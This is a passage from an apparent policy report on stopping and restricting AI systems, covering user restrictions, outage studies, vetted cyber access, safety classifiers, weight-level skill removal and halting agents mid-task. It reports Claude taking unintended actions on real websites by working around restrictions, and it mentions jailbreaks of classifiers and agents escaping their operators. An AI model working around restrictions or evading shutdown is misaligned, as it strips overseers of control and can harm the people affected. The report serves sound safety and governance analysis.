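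The models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who both usually answered "no stop" would often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. Perez settled disagreements partly by rules he had fixed in advance and partly by his own judgment. Under those rules, he counted doubtful cases as stops. Counting them as non-stops would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

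Most of the 241 stops came from an organisation's decision. Developers and other private bodies made 76 of them, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, account for the remaining 32.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, either nobody had the technical means or nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them. Which of the two was missing depends strongly on the type of harm:

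| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 physical cases without technical means, mostly because of self-harm or bad medical advice. The technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases.

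The overall 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because victims mainly lacked a legal right to have the material removed. When he reversed the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement, the share fell to 68% at the lowest. But the rule also appeared in both models' reasoning in 249 of the 506 cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps, the share would fall to about 41%. The finding about physical harm does not depend on the rule in this way.

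The database also leaves out many successful stops, since a harm that someone quietly prevents rarely makes the news. A withdrawal after the harm is over does not count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez's data list no stop for the incident.

Perez's categories show who stopped a system but not how much of it they stopped, so we can't tell from his data how often people use partial restrictions. He does describe a large one, the US road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

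### Restrictions on users, versions and tools

AI companies have recently restricted their services in several ways:

| Case | What the company restricted | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat, for users under 18 | Lawsuits and pressure from regulators | Four weeks' notice; in force from November 25, 2025 |
| Grok on X | Image generation, for users who don't pay | Public outcry over sexualised images | January 2026; broader measures within a week |
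| GPT-4o | One update to the model | Excessively flattering answers | April 2025; withdrawn within days |
| Claude | Live internet access, in internal evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | October 2026 |

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that Character.AI, which lets people talk with AI characters, announced the ban on October 29, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children. According to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*, teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, then for less and less time until the ban took effect. Afterwards they could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. This was a graduated shutdown for one class of users, with a frequency limit, then the loss of a capability, and a fallback.

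Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would verify ages. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought losing their chatbots might put some children at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company said it had consulted experts in teen safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Nobody appears to have published a study of how teenagers fared after the ban, or of whether the gradual reduction helped.

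The restriction on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was less well matched to the danger. Users on the social network X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Around January 9, 2026, Grok began telling users who asked for images that only paying subscribers could get them. Critics called this "insulting" and "not effective".

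Limiting some of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers had two weaknesses. Subscribers could still make the same images, so the paywall restricted who could use the harmful capability without removing it. It also covered only one route to the tool. Gold's *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation* found that an "edit image" button on X still let anyone use Grok to alter a picture. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky" and saw it as a way to sell subscriptions. However, payment details can make an abuser easier to identify, and early news reports described a noticeable drop in explicit deepfakes.

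On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people. It kept its existing paywall as an "extra layer of protection", according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok. A partial restriction that is too weak can therefore lead others to impose a total one.

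A company can restrict a single version of a model with less disruption. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI says it first changed the model's system prompt as a quick remedy, then a day later began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Users had a working chatbot throughout because the older version was a ready and familiar fallback.

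Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The company suspended one tool, live internet access, for all its internal evaluations. Customers lost nothing, but evaluations without live internet access may be less able to show what a model would do with it.

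Restrictions on a single capability have a longer history. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after Gemini produced historically inaccurate ones, but left the rest of the chatbot running. Google began restoring the feature about six months later, starting with paying users.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The companies in these cases did not publish comparisons with similar, unrestricted users. Italy's block on ChatGPT allows such a comparison because it did not apply in neighbouring countries. The data protection authority imposed the block at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and ChatGPT returned in late April after OpenAI responded to them. The studies of the block measure programmers' work, so they show what users lost but not whether anyone's privacy improved.

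*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers Italy's block of ChatGPT. It compares the work of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in the four working days before the block and the four after it. The users were in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Overall, Italian users were about as productive as before. The one clear loss was in closing "issues", which are reported bugs and other small tasks. On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the block lowered this by about 0.45 percentage points, or nearly a third.

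Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did more work without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 gave novices code with errors they could not spot, although it may simply have distracted them. The effect was largest in the first two days and then shrank.

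*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier paper by the same economists, used a smaller group of users and found that output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The later paper replaces it and reports a quite different result, which shows how sensitive results over a few days are to the choice of users and measures.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block for longer, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity (new projects, changes to code and proposed changes) by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the other study.

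Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period to study because programming goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That could explain the contradiction if novices at first wrote more reliable code without ChatGPT and later got stuck on problems it would have helped them solve. But the two studies also use different measures and comparison countries. The month-long estimate is the better guide to a long shutdown, but neither study gives a reliable figure for the first few days.

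Neither study measures a complete loss of AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If many programmers got around the block, both studies understate its full effect. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they were unlikely to have changed their results much.

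### What stops during an outage

Accidental outages provide more recent evidence. They can be more informative than deliberate restrictions because companies don't choose them in response to customer behavior, but they aren't entirely random. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and internet companies since January 2025. Excess demand caused 19% of the longer AI model outages with a known cause, and those outages would tend to happen when people are working hardest.

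Wu used the registry to study automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a trading program and when that program trades. These programs make money by, for example, buying a currency on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. Wu compared days with and without outages at Anthropic or OpenAI, adjusting for the month and the day of the week.

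An eight-hour outage cut the number of traders releasing a new program that day to 67% of the usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). The number was 82% of the usual level one day later, 66% two days later and 123% three days later, although the 82% and 123% figures could be due to chance. Traders seem to have postponed some releases and caught up later. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, a loss of about 0.6 of an ordinary day's releases, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

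Programs already in use kept running as before. During outages at any of the AI companies, trades that exploit price differences ran at 99% of their usual rate (96% to 102%). The same traders released about as many contracts of other kinds as usual, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. But forced sales of borrowers' collateral ran at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate during outages in the main comparisons, and Wu could not establish why.

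The blockchain does not record who uses AI, so the evidence for dependence is indirect. But the pattern matters for shutdowns, because software written with a model's help does not need the model to run. Switching off a model would slow a criminal who is still developing malicious code, but would not disable code the criminal has already released.

People also use AI to decide which stocks to buy and sell. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Cheng's university, SMU in Singapore, reports that trading on the NYSE was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the effect was stronger for companies that had just released news. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail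 investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow the AI's reading of the market after ChatGPT's release, but stopped doing so during outages.

Share prices also varied less while ChatGPT was down, which counts as a calmer market by the standard of the trading-halt studies. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a loss of informed trading, and find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Judging the outages by volatility alone would therefore be misleading, and an AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in activity as a fall in harm.

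Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Several put tasks off until the study was over, accepted lower-quality writing or worked overtime. Some turned to colleagues and found them more helpful than the AI, and some felt that their work was their own again. The group was small and had chosen to take part. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study probably missed people for whom the loss would have been worst.

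### Distress after a model changes

Replika, an app that offers AI companions, abruptly removed erotic role-play in 2023 but left the rest of the service running. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats this as a natural experiment. After the change, users tended to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, and this feeling predicted mourning. The researchers had expected the worst reaction when a change felt like rejection. On this evidence, an operator can't assume that a narrow restriction will be mild for people who use a chatbot for company. A companion that remains available but turns its user down may hurt more than an ordinary loss of service.

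In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, prompting the largest protest against the loss of an AI model. In response, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts, but withdrew it in 2026. A user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) compared the replacement to losing a companion.

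*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Others had practical complaints, and one user called the removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many wanted to choose their model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of posts, also found complaints about short notice, the pace of the withdrawal and the readiness of the replacement, all of which a company can plan.

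The figures describe people who protested, so they don't show how common distress was among all GPT-4o users, and they don't show how long it lasted. The protest may still have a lasting effect on safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A company that has given way once may find it harder to withdraw such a model when there is a serious reason to do so.

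OpenAI's two withdrawals in 2025 suggest that a restriction is likely to cause less distress if it comes soon after release. In April, OpenAI removed an update that was a few days old and restored the model people were used to. In August, it removed a model that people had used for more than a year. However, the two withdrawals also differed in their reasons and in the quality of the replacement.

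### Whether AI restrictions calm harm or amplify it

No study of these cases measures how much harm a restriction prevented. The drop in deepfakes on Grok comes closest, but a simple count could badly overstate the effect. Suppose users make 1,000 abusive images an hour by asking Grok in replies, 900 of them from free accounts. A paywall on replies leaves 100, an apparent fall of 90%. But if users make 40% of the blocked images with the edit button instead and 20% with another company's tool, they are still making 640 images an hour, a fall of only 36%.

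Restricting an AI tool can make harm worse if users move to another with weaker safeguards. The jump in VPN searches in Italy shows that some people look for a way around a block, but nobody appears to have measured where teenagers went after leaving Character.AI, or whether they were safer there. An independent survey before and after such a ban could find this out even though the company's own records end when the user leaves.

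There is also no evidence that AI users rush to use a service before it closes, as traders may do before a halt. Researchers could look for such a rush in the four weeks before Character.AI's ban, though the shrinking daily limit may have prevented one by keeping users from having long final conversations. Preventing a rush is an advantage of reducing use in steps over announcing a date and leaving the service fully open until then.

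The harms to users are better documented. Programmers in Italy lost a modest amount of work, and the traders in Wu's study made up part of their lost work within days. Both groups had other AI tools, and many people now rely on AI far more than they did in 2023, so a long shutdown of several models could do much more harm. There is good evidence that some users become distressed, but no estimate of how often this happens.

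Notice and a tested replacement would reduce both problems. The right amount of notice depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. Character.AI could give four weeks because it was protecting the users who would lose access. X had no such reason to wait, since people using Grok to undress strangers in images were harming others for as long as they had access.

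## Separating users, capabilities and domains

X's paywall on Grok restricted users, but the danger lay in a capability. An operator can choose a better-fitting restriction only if it has built one beforehand. Restricting some users requires knowing something about them, restricting a capability requires a way to detect or remove it, and restricting a domain (a field of use such as medicine) requires evidence of what people do with the answers.

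### Identity checks and entitlements

The most developed systems for separating users are vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity. Classifiers that stop attackers also obstruct defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. AI companies therefore loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

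Anthropic started with about 50 partner organisations in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It now takes applications from security workers generally and sorts them into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
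| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

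An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number and, for the higher tiers, evidence of its testing work. Anthropic also requires protection against stolen logins, because anyone using one would also get the looser safeguards.

Reviews for Red Team Access currently take more than two weeks because of high demand, so an operator that wants to keep hospitals or power companies connected during an emergency should vet them in advance.

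Approval creates an entitlement, a record that certain accounts may use certain abilities. The operator's servers must check this record on every request. In Anthropic's system, an administrator attaches the entitlement to a workspace, a part of the customer's account with its own members. *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the looser safeguards apply only to requests from workspaces that meet the requirements. If a customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users falls again. This small, automatic restriction has a trigger and a condition for restoring access, but its scope is crude because one extra member can cut off the whole team.

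OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Even approved users get the looser safeguards only if they turn them on for a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, the request must also come from an approved project and a listed IP address.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares OpenAI's access tiers on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login system. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most advanced requests. OpenAI could therefore stop everyone from using its models for this advanced work by withdrawing the specialised ones, while Blue users continued their ordinary defensive work.

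These figures measure what each tier can do, but they provide little evidence about whether the right people are in it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Neither company appears to have published a test of how often impostors pass its checks.

An operator needs only one fact about each user to restrict access by age or location, but the simple ways of checking it are unreliable. A child can type a false birth date, and a VPN can hide a user's country. Nationality is even harder to verify, which is why the US order of June 2026 became what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls "a de facto global shutdown".

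### Privacy and hidden users

Vetting people once is not enough, because an approved user can later do something harmful, perhaps in small steps that each look innocent. To detect this, the operator has to keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days by default, which reduces privacy for the public as well as for vetted users. The company says it logs every time an employee views the data and almost always deletes the data after 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility".

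*Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an alternative that Anthropic is developing, in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own storage. This would reduce how much data Anthropic holds, but it isn't generally available yet.

Cloud platforms and resellers create another problem because they stand between the operator and the model's users. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, does not yet allow human review of requests that automated checks have flagged. Anthropic normally requires such reviews, so it does not offer the vetting programme to most Bedrock customers.

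Anthropic's rules for firms that serve others depend on how much control the end customer has. A security firm can get approval to use Claude on a client's systems if its own staff run the model and the client sees only finished work. A product that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output can qualify for the lowest tier. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar OpenAI rule for its partners, under which an approved firm's access does not pass to its customers.

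These rules keep end users away from the model, so there is no need to identify them. Ordinary chat products can't do this because they exist to let people write prompts. For those products, an operator could require each firm to send a consistent code for every end user. The operator could then block one person without learning who they are or cutting off the firm's other customers.

### Classifiers that divert requests

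An operator can restrict a capability by putting classifiers around the model or by removing the skill from its weights. Anthropic's first published classifier system screened questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

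*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both computation and refusals. It judges each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless out of context. A light first check runs on every exchange, using numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computation, so the first check can be oversensitive without causing many refusals. The combined system used a fortieth of the computation of an earlier single classifier and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

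That last figure comes from running the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. Before imposing a restriction, an operator could use the same method to find out how many people it would affect.

Testers also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single technique that got all eight answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the testing programme did find such techniques for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The low refusal rate applies only to this narrow set of subjects. The researchers all work for Anthropic.

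Broader classifiers interrupt more harmless work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two tests of Fable 5, whose classifiers cover much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on. A change of model alone probably can't explain such a large drop, so blocked questions may have been counted as wrong.

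On the other test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but only 17.6% of those on which the classifiers diverted work to Opus 4.8. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that diversion affected about 15% of the tasks and lowered the overall rate by less than a percentage point. A restriction can thus have little effect on average while greatly hurting one group, such as scientists.

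Anthropic says its classifiers for Opus 5 models also check files, search results and the model's memory, so a document can trigger a diversion even if the user's own words are harmless. Better training can offset some of these drawbacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking than Fable 5, a wider safety margin, but says Fable 5.1's classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

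### Removing a skill from the weights

Classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights, but removing the skill itself would.

The usual approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject. This often hides the knowledge without erasing it. Rephrased questions, jailbreaks or further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back.

Developers can instead keep dangerous texts out of the training data, but they have to find those texts among an enormous number of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant material. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

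*Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the texts but controlling where the model stores what it learns from them. Shilov and colleagues improved this method. Training normally adjusts weights throughout a model after each batch of text. In their version, which they call selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject and then treats texts in three ways:

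- If a text is clearly about the subject, training changes only the reserved weights.
- If it is clearly about something else, the model has to process it with the reserved weights switched off.
- If its subject is uncertain, training can change all the weights.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the knowledge. The method tolerates some labelling errors because unlabelled texts on the subject also mostly change the reserved weights once those weights have begun to specialise.

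Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data with the same level of other knowledge. Training took about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

They then retrained the models on biology to see how easily the knowledge returned. After ordinary unlearning, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to catch up with a normal model. After selective masking, it needed 92 million, the same as after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After a filter that removed only biology articles, it needed 85 million.

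The removal is therefore much more durable than unlearning, but someone who has the weights and enough text can still reverse it. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well it predicted biology text, which is very different from carrying out a dangerous experiment. In a separate test on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew. If this trend continues at much larger sizes, the method will be more useful for leading models. Even then, a strong model might work out some of what it had lost from a textbook pasted into the prompt.

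A developer could in principle keep two versions of the model, the full one and the one with the reserved weights removed. It could serve the full version to vetted biologists and the reduced version to everyone else, then switch the biologists to the reduced version in an emergency. But the developer has to choose which subject to reserve weights for before training. When Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. To remove the skill involved from the model itself, a developer that had reserved no weights for it would have had to retrain the model or use unlearning.

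### Why domains are hard to enforce

A ban on image generation is easy to enforce because images are easy to recognise and often come from a separate tool that the operator can switch off. A ban on medical use is harder to enforce because it depends on what someone does with an answer. For example, a worried parent, a nurse, a student and a novelist may all use the same words to ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child. An operator that blocks the subject refuses all four, while one that relies on its terms of service may stop none of them.

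The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a finer boundary.

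About two months later, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now reach Fable 5, while requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it does not report how many dangerous requests the new version misses that the old one would have stopped.

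When a request's wording doesn't reveal its purpose, operators can ask for outside evidence. Anthropic requires internal testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each penetration test, since the model can't tell who owns a network. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI has trained its newest security model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, though this still depends on the researcher setting them honestly.

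An operator that wants to restrict a domain usually has to restrict something it can observe. It can block a subject, which produces many false positives, or bar certain customers, such as firms that sell a diagnosis app. Barring those firms would not stop a hospital from using a general chatbot for diagnosis, so the operator may need both restrictions.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Flagged requests go to a weaker model that can't help with the harmful ones, and a harmless request loses a fifth of its value when the weaker model answers it.

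Now suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests, and the catch rate falls to 60%. The operator has also prepared a wider setting, which catches 90% of the disguised requests but flags 5% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests affected | Service lost, in whole requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | 0 |
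| Diversion, 99% caught | 1 | 99,999 diverted | 20,000 |
| Diversion under attack, 60% caught | 40 | 99,999 diverted | 20,000 |
| Wider diversion under attack, 90% caught | 10 | 499,995 diverted | 100,000 |
| Total shutdown | 0 | 9,999,900 refused | 9,999,900 |

The best response depends on how much damage one harmful answer does, measured by the number of harmless answers it would take to make up for it. At a 99% catch rate, moving from diversion to total shutdown stops one more harmful answer a day but also prevents almost ten million harmless ones, so it makes sense only if one harmful answer outweighs about that many harmless ones. That could be true of a usable pathogen design but is very unlikely to be true of a phishing email.

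Under attack, a total shutdown stops 40 more harmful answers for the same loss of harmless ones, so the threshold falls to about 250,000 and the case for a shutdown becomes 40 times stronger. The case for diversion over no action hardly changes, because its threshold rises only from about 200 harmless answers at the 99% rate to about 330 at the 60% rate. An operator should therefore keep a classifier that misses some harmful requests running while it considers a stronger measure.

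The wider setting is better than the original one if a harmful answer outweighs about 2,700 harmless ones. Having the wider setting ready raises the threshold for a total shutdown from about 250,000 to about 990,000.

Counting requests doesn't account for users who keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, someone who tries three times gets through 78% of the time, compared with 3% when the classifier catches 99% of attempts. The operator therefore needs to monitor accounts as well as requests. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before people use them widely.

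Even at the 99% catch rate, only about one flagged request in 1,000 is harmful in this example, so a single flag is a poor reason to suspend anyone. Repeated flags are better evidence, except for people such as virologists, whose ordinary work triggers the classifier every day. The operator can identify those accounts by their vetted entitlements.

### From one account to a whole data centre

Organisations other than the operator can also stop an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe levels at which someone could intervene, from software down to hardware. Each level has an owner who is technically able to act but may have no other connection with the AI company. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. The table combines their examples for networks and hardware with one for accounts.

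| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Stop one request or session | Suspend a company's account | Everyone at that company |
| Network | Block one IP address, which identifies an internet connection | Cut the links among many addresses | People who share those connections |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Users of every model and service there |

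Some businesses can already buy tools that stop AI activity at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It works by blocking the credentials that agents need to reach other systems.

Network and hardware controls are poorly suited to stopping individual users. A whole office or university may share one IP address. A chip in a large AI service may be processing requests from many customers at once, and when it goes offline, the service sends the next request to another chip. Disconnecting one chip so briefly interrupts some innocent users and hardly affects the person the operator wants to stop. Hardware controls make more sense when the system itself is the danger and software controls have failed.

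Several proposals would make hardware controls less crude. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips and ways to classify what a data centre is computing, along with chip kill switches. Slower connections would hinder very large AI systems more than small jobs. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. If the licences were short-lived, a restriction would take effect unless someone renewed permission, whereas most AI services now run until someone stops them.

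Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will end an incident. This requires knowing where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant level, how to reach them and how to check that the action worked. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions by different organisations. Preparation therefore involves compiling a list of contacts as well as building technical controls.

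### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can remove the download page and warn users, but it can't recall the copies. The commentator adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that a government's off switch therefore works only on models that a company serves from its own machines.

Removing a skill from the weights is most valuable for downloadable models, because every copy will lack the skill, while classifiers aren't included with the copies. The relearning results also matter most for these models, because anyone with a copy can try to retrain the skill.

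Large models still need powerful chips, which many people rent. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* compares renting with buying. A cloud company can check its customers, see how much computing they use and cut them off at any time, while nobody can control how a buyer uses chips after an ordinary sale. If a downloadable model proved dangerous, governments could ask the large cloud companies to stop hosting it. That would end the most convenient access for most people, but owners of suitable hardware could keep running it. The developer can best restrict such a model before release, when it can still filter the training data, mask a subject or withhold the weights.

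## Stopping and restarting AI agents in the middle of their work

Cutting off the model behind an agent can leave much of the agent's work in progress, whereas cutting off a chatbot ends the conversation. Other programs carry out the agent model's requests, sometimes hours later. The trading programs in Wu's study similarly kept running while AI services were down.

Take an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices, checks them against orders and sends instructions to the bank. At 2 p.m. on a Friday, the head of finance discovers that the agent has paid a fraudster posing as a supplier, and cuts off its access to the model. Several things carry on:

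- The bank still holds 30 payments that the agent scheduled for 5 p.m., and will make them.
- One transfer is half finished. The money has left the bank, but the agent had not yet recorded it in the accounts, so whoever takes over may pay the invoice twice.
- The agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open the company's accounts, still work for anyone who has a copy.
- A sub-agent, to which the agent had handed part of the job, uses another company's model and is still emailing suppliers.
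- A program on a second server starts a new copy of the agent whenever the first one stops responding.

If the company has set up an automatic fallback, the agent may even switch to another model and continue paying.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves something running or undone. For example, if the server running the agent's program is stopped, someone can restart the program on a different server. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show what happened, and it doesn't reverse payments already made. Different firms usually control these places, so the company may need help from its model provider, its cloud provider and its bank.

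### When an abrupt stop does harm

Perez compares AI agents with escalators, process plants and railways. An escalator is the easiest to stop because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Even so, engineers reserve the abrupt stop for emergencies and use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually, for ordinary halts.

A process plant, such as a refinery, has to be shut down in sequence because it holds materials under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Engineers decide in advance what counts as a safe state and which steps lead to it. They often design the controls so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards that state. Stopping an AI agent partway through a payment poses a similar problem, because it is safe to stop before the payment starts or after it has been recorded, but not in between.

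Stopping a train requires coordination, because a stopped train is a danger to the train behind it. In 1898, the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard a charge and then saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The same default would suit agents that depend on one another. If the payments agent asks a fraud-checking agent for approval and gets no reply, it should hold the payment.

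Some stop procedures let people finish whatever is most dangerous to interrupt. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get off safely. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it allowed aircraft already in the air to land as planned.

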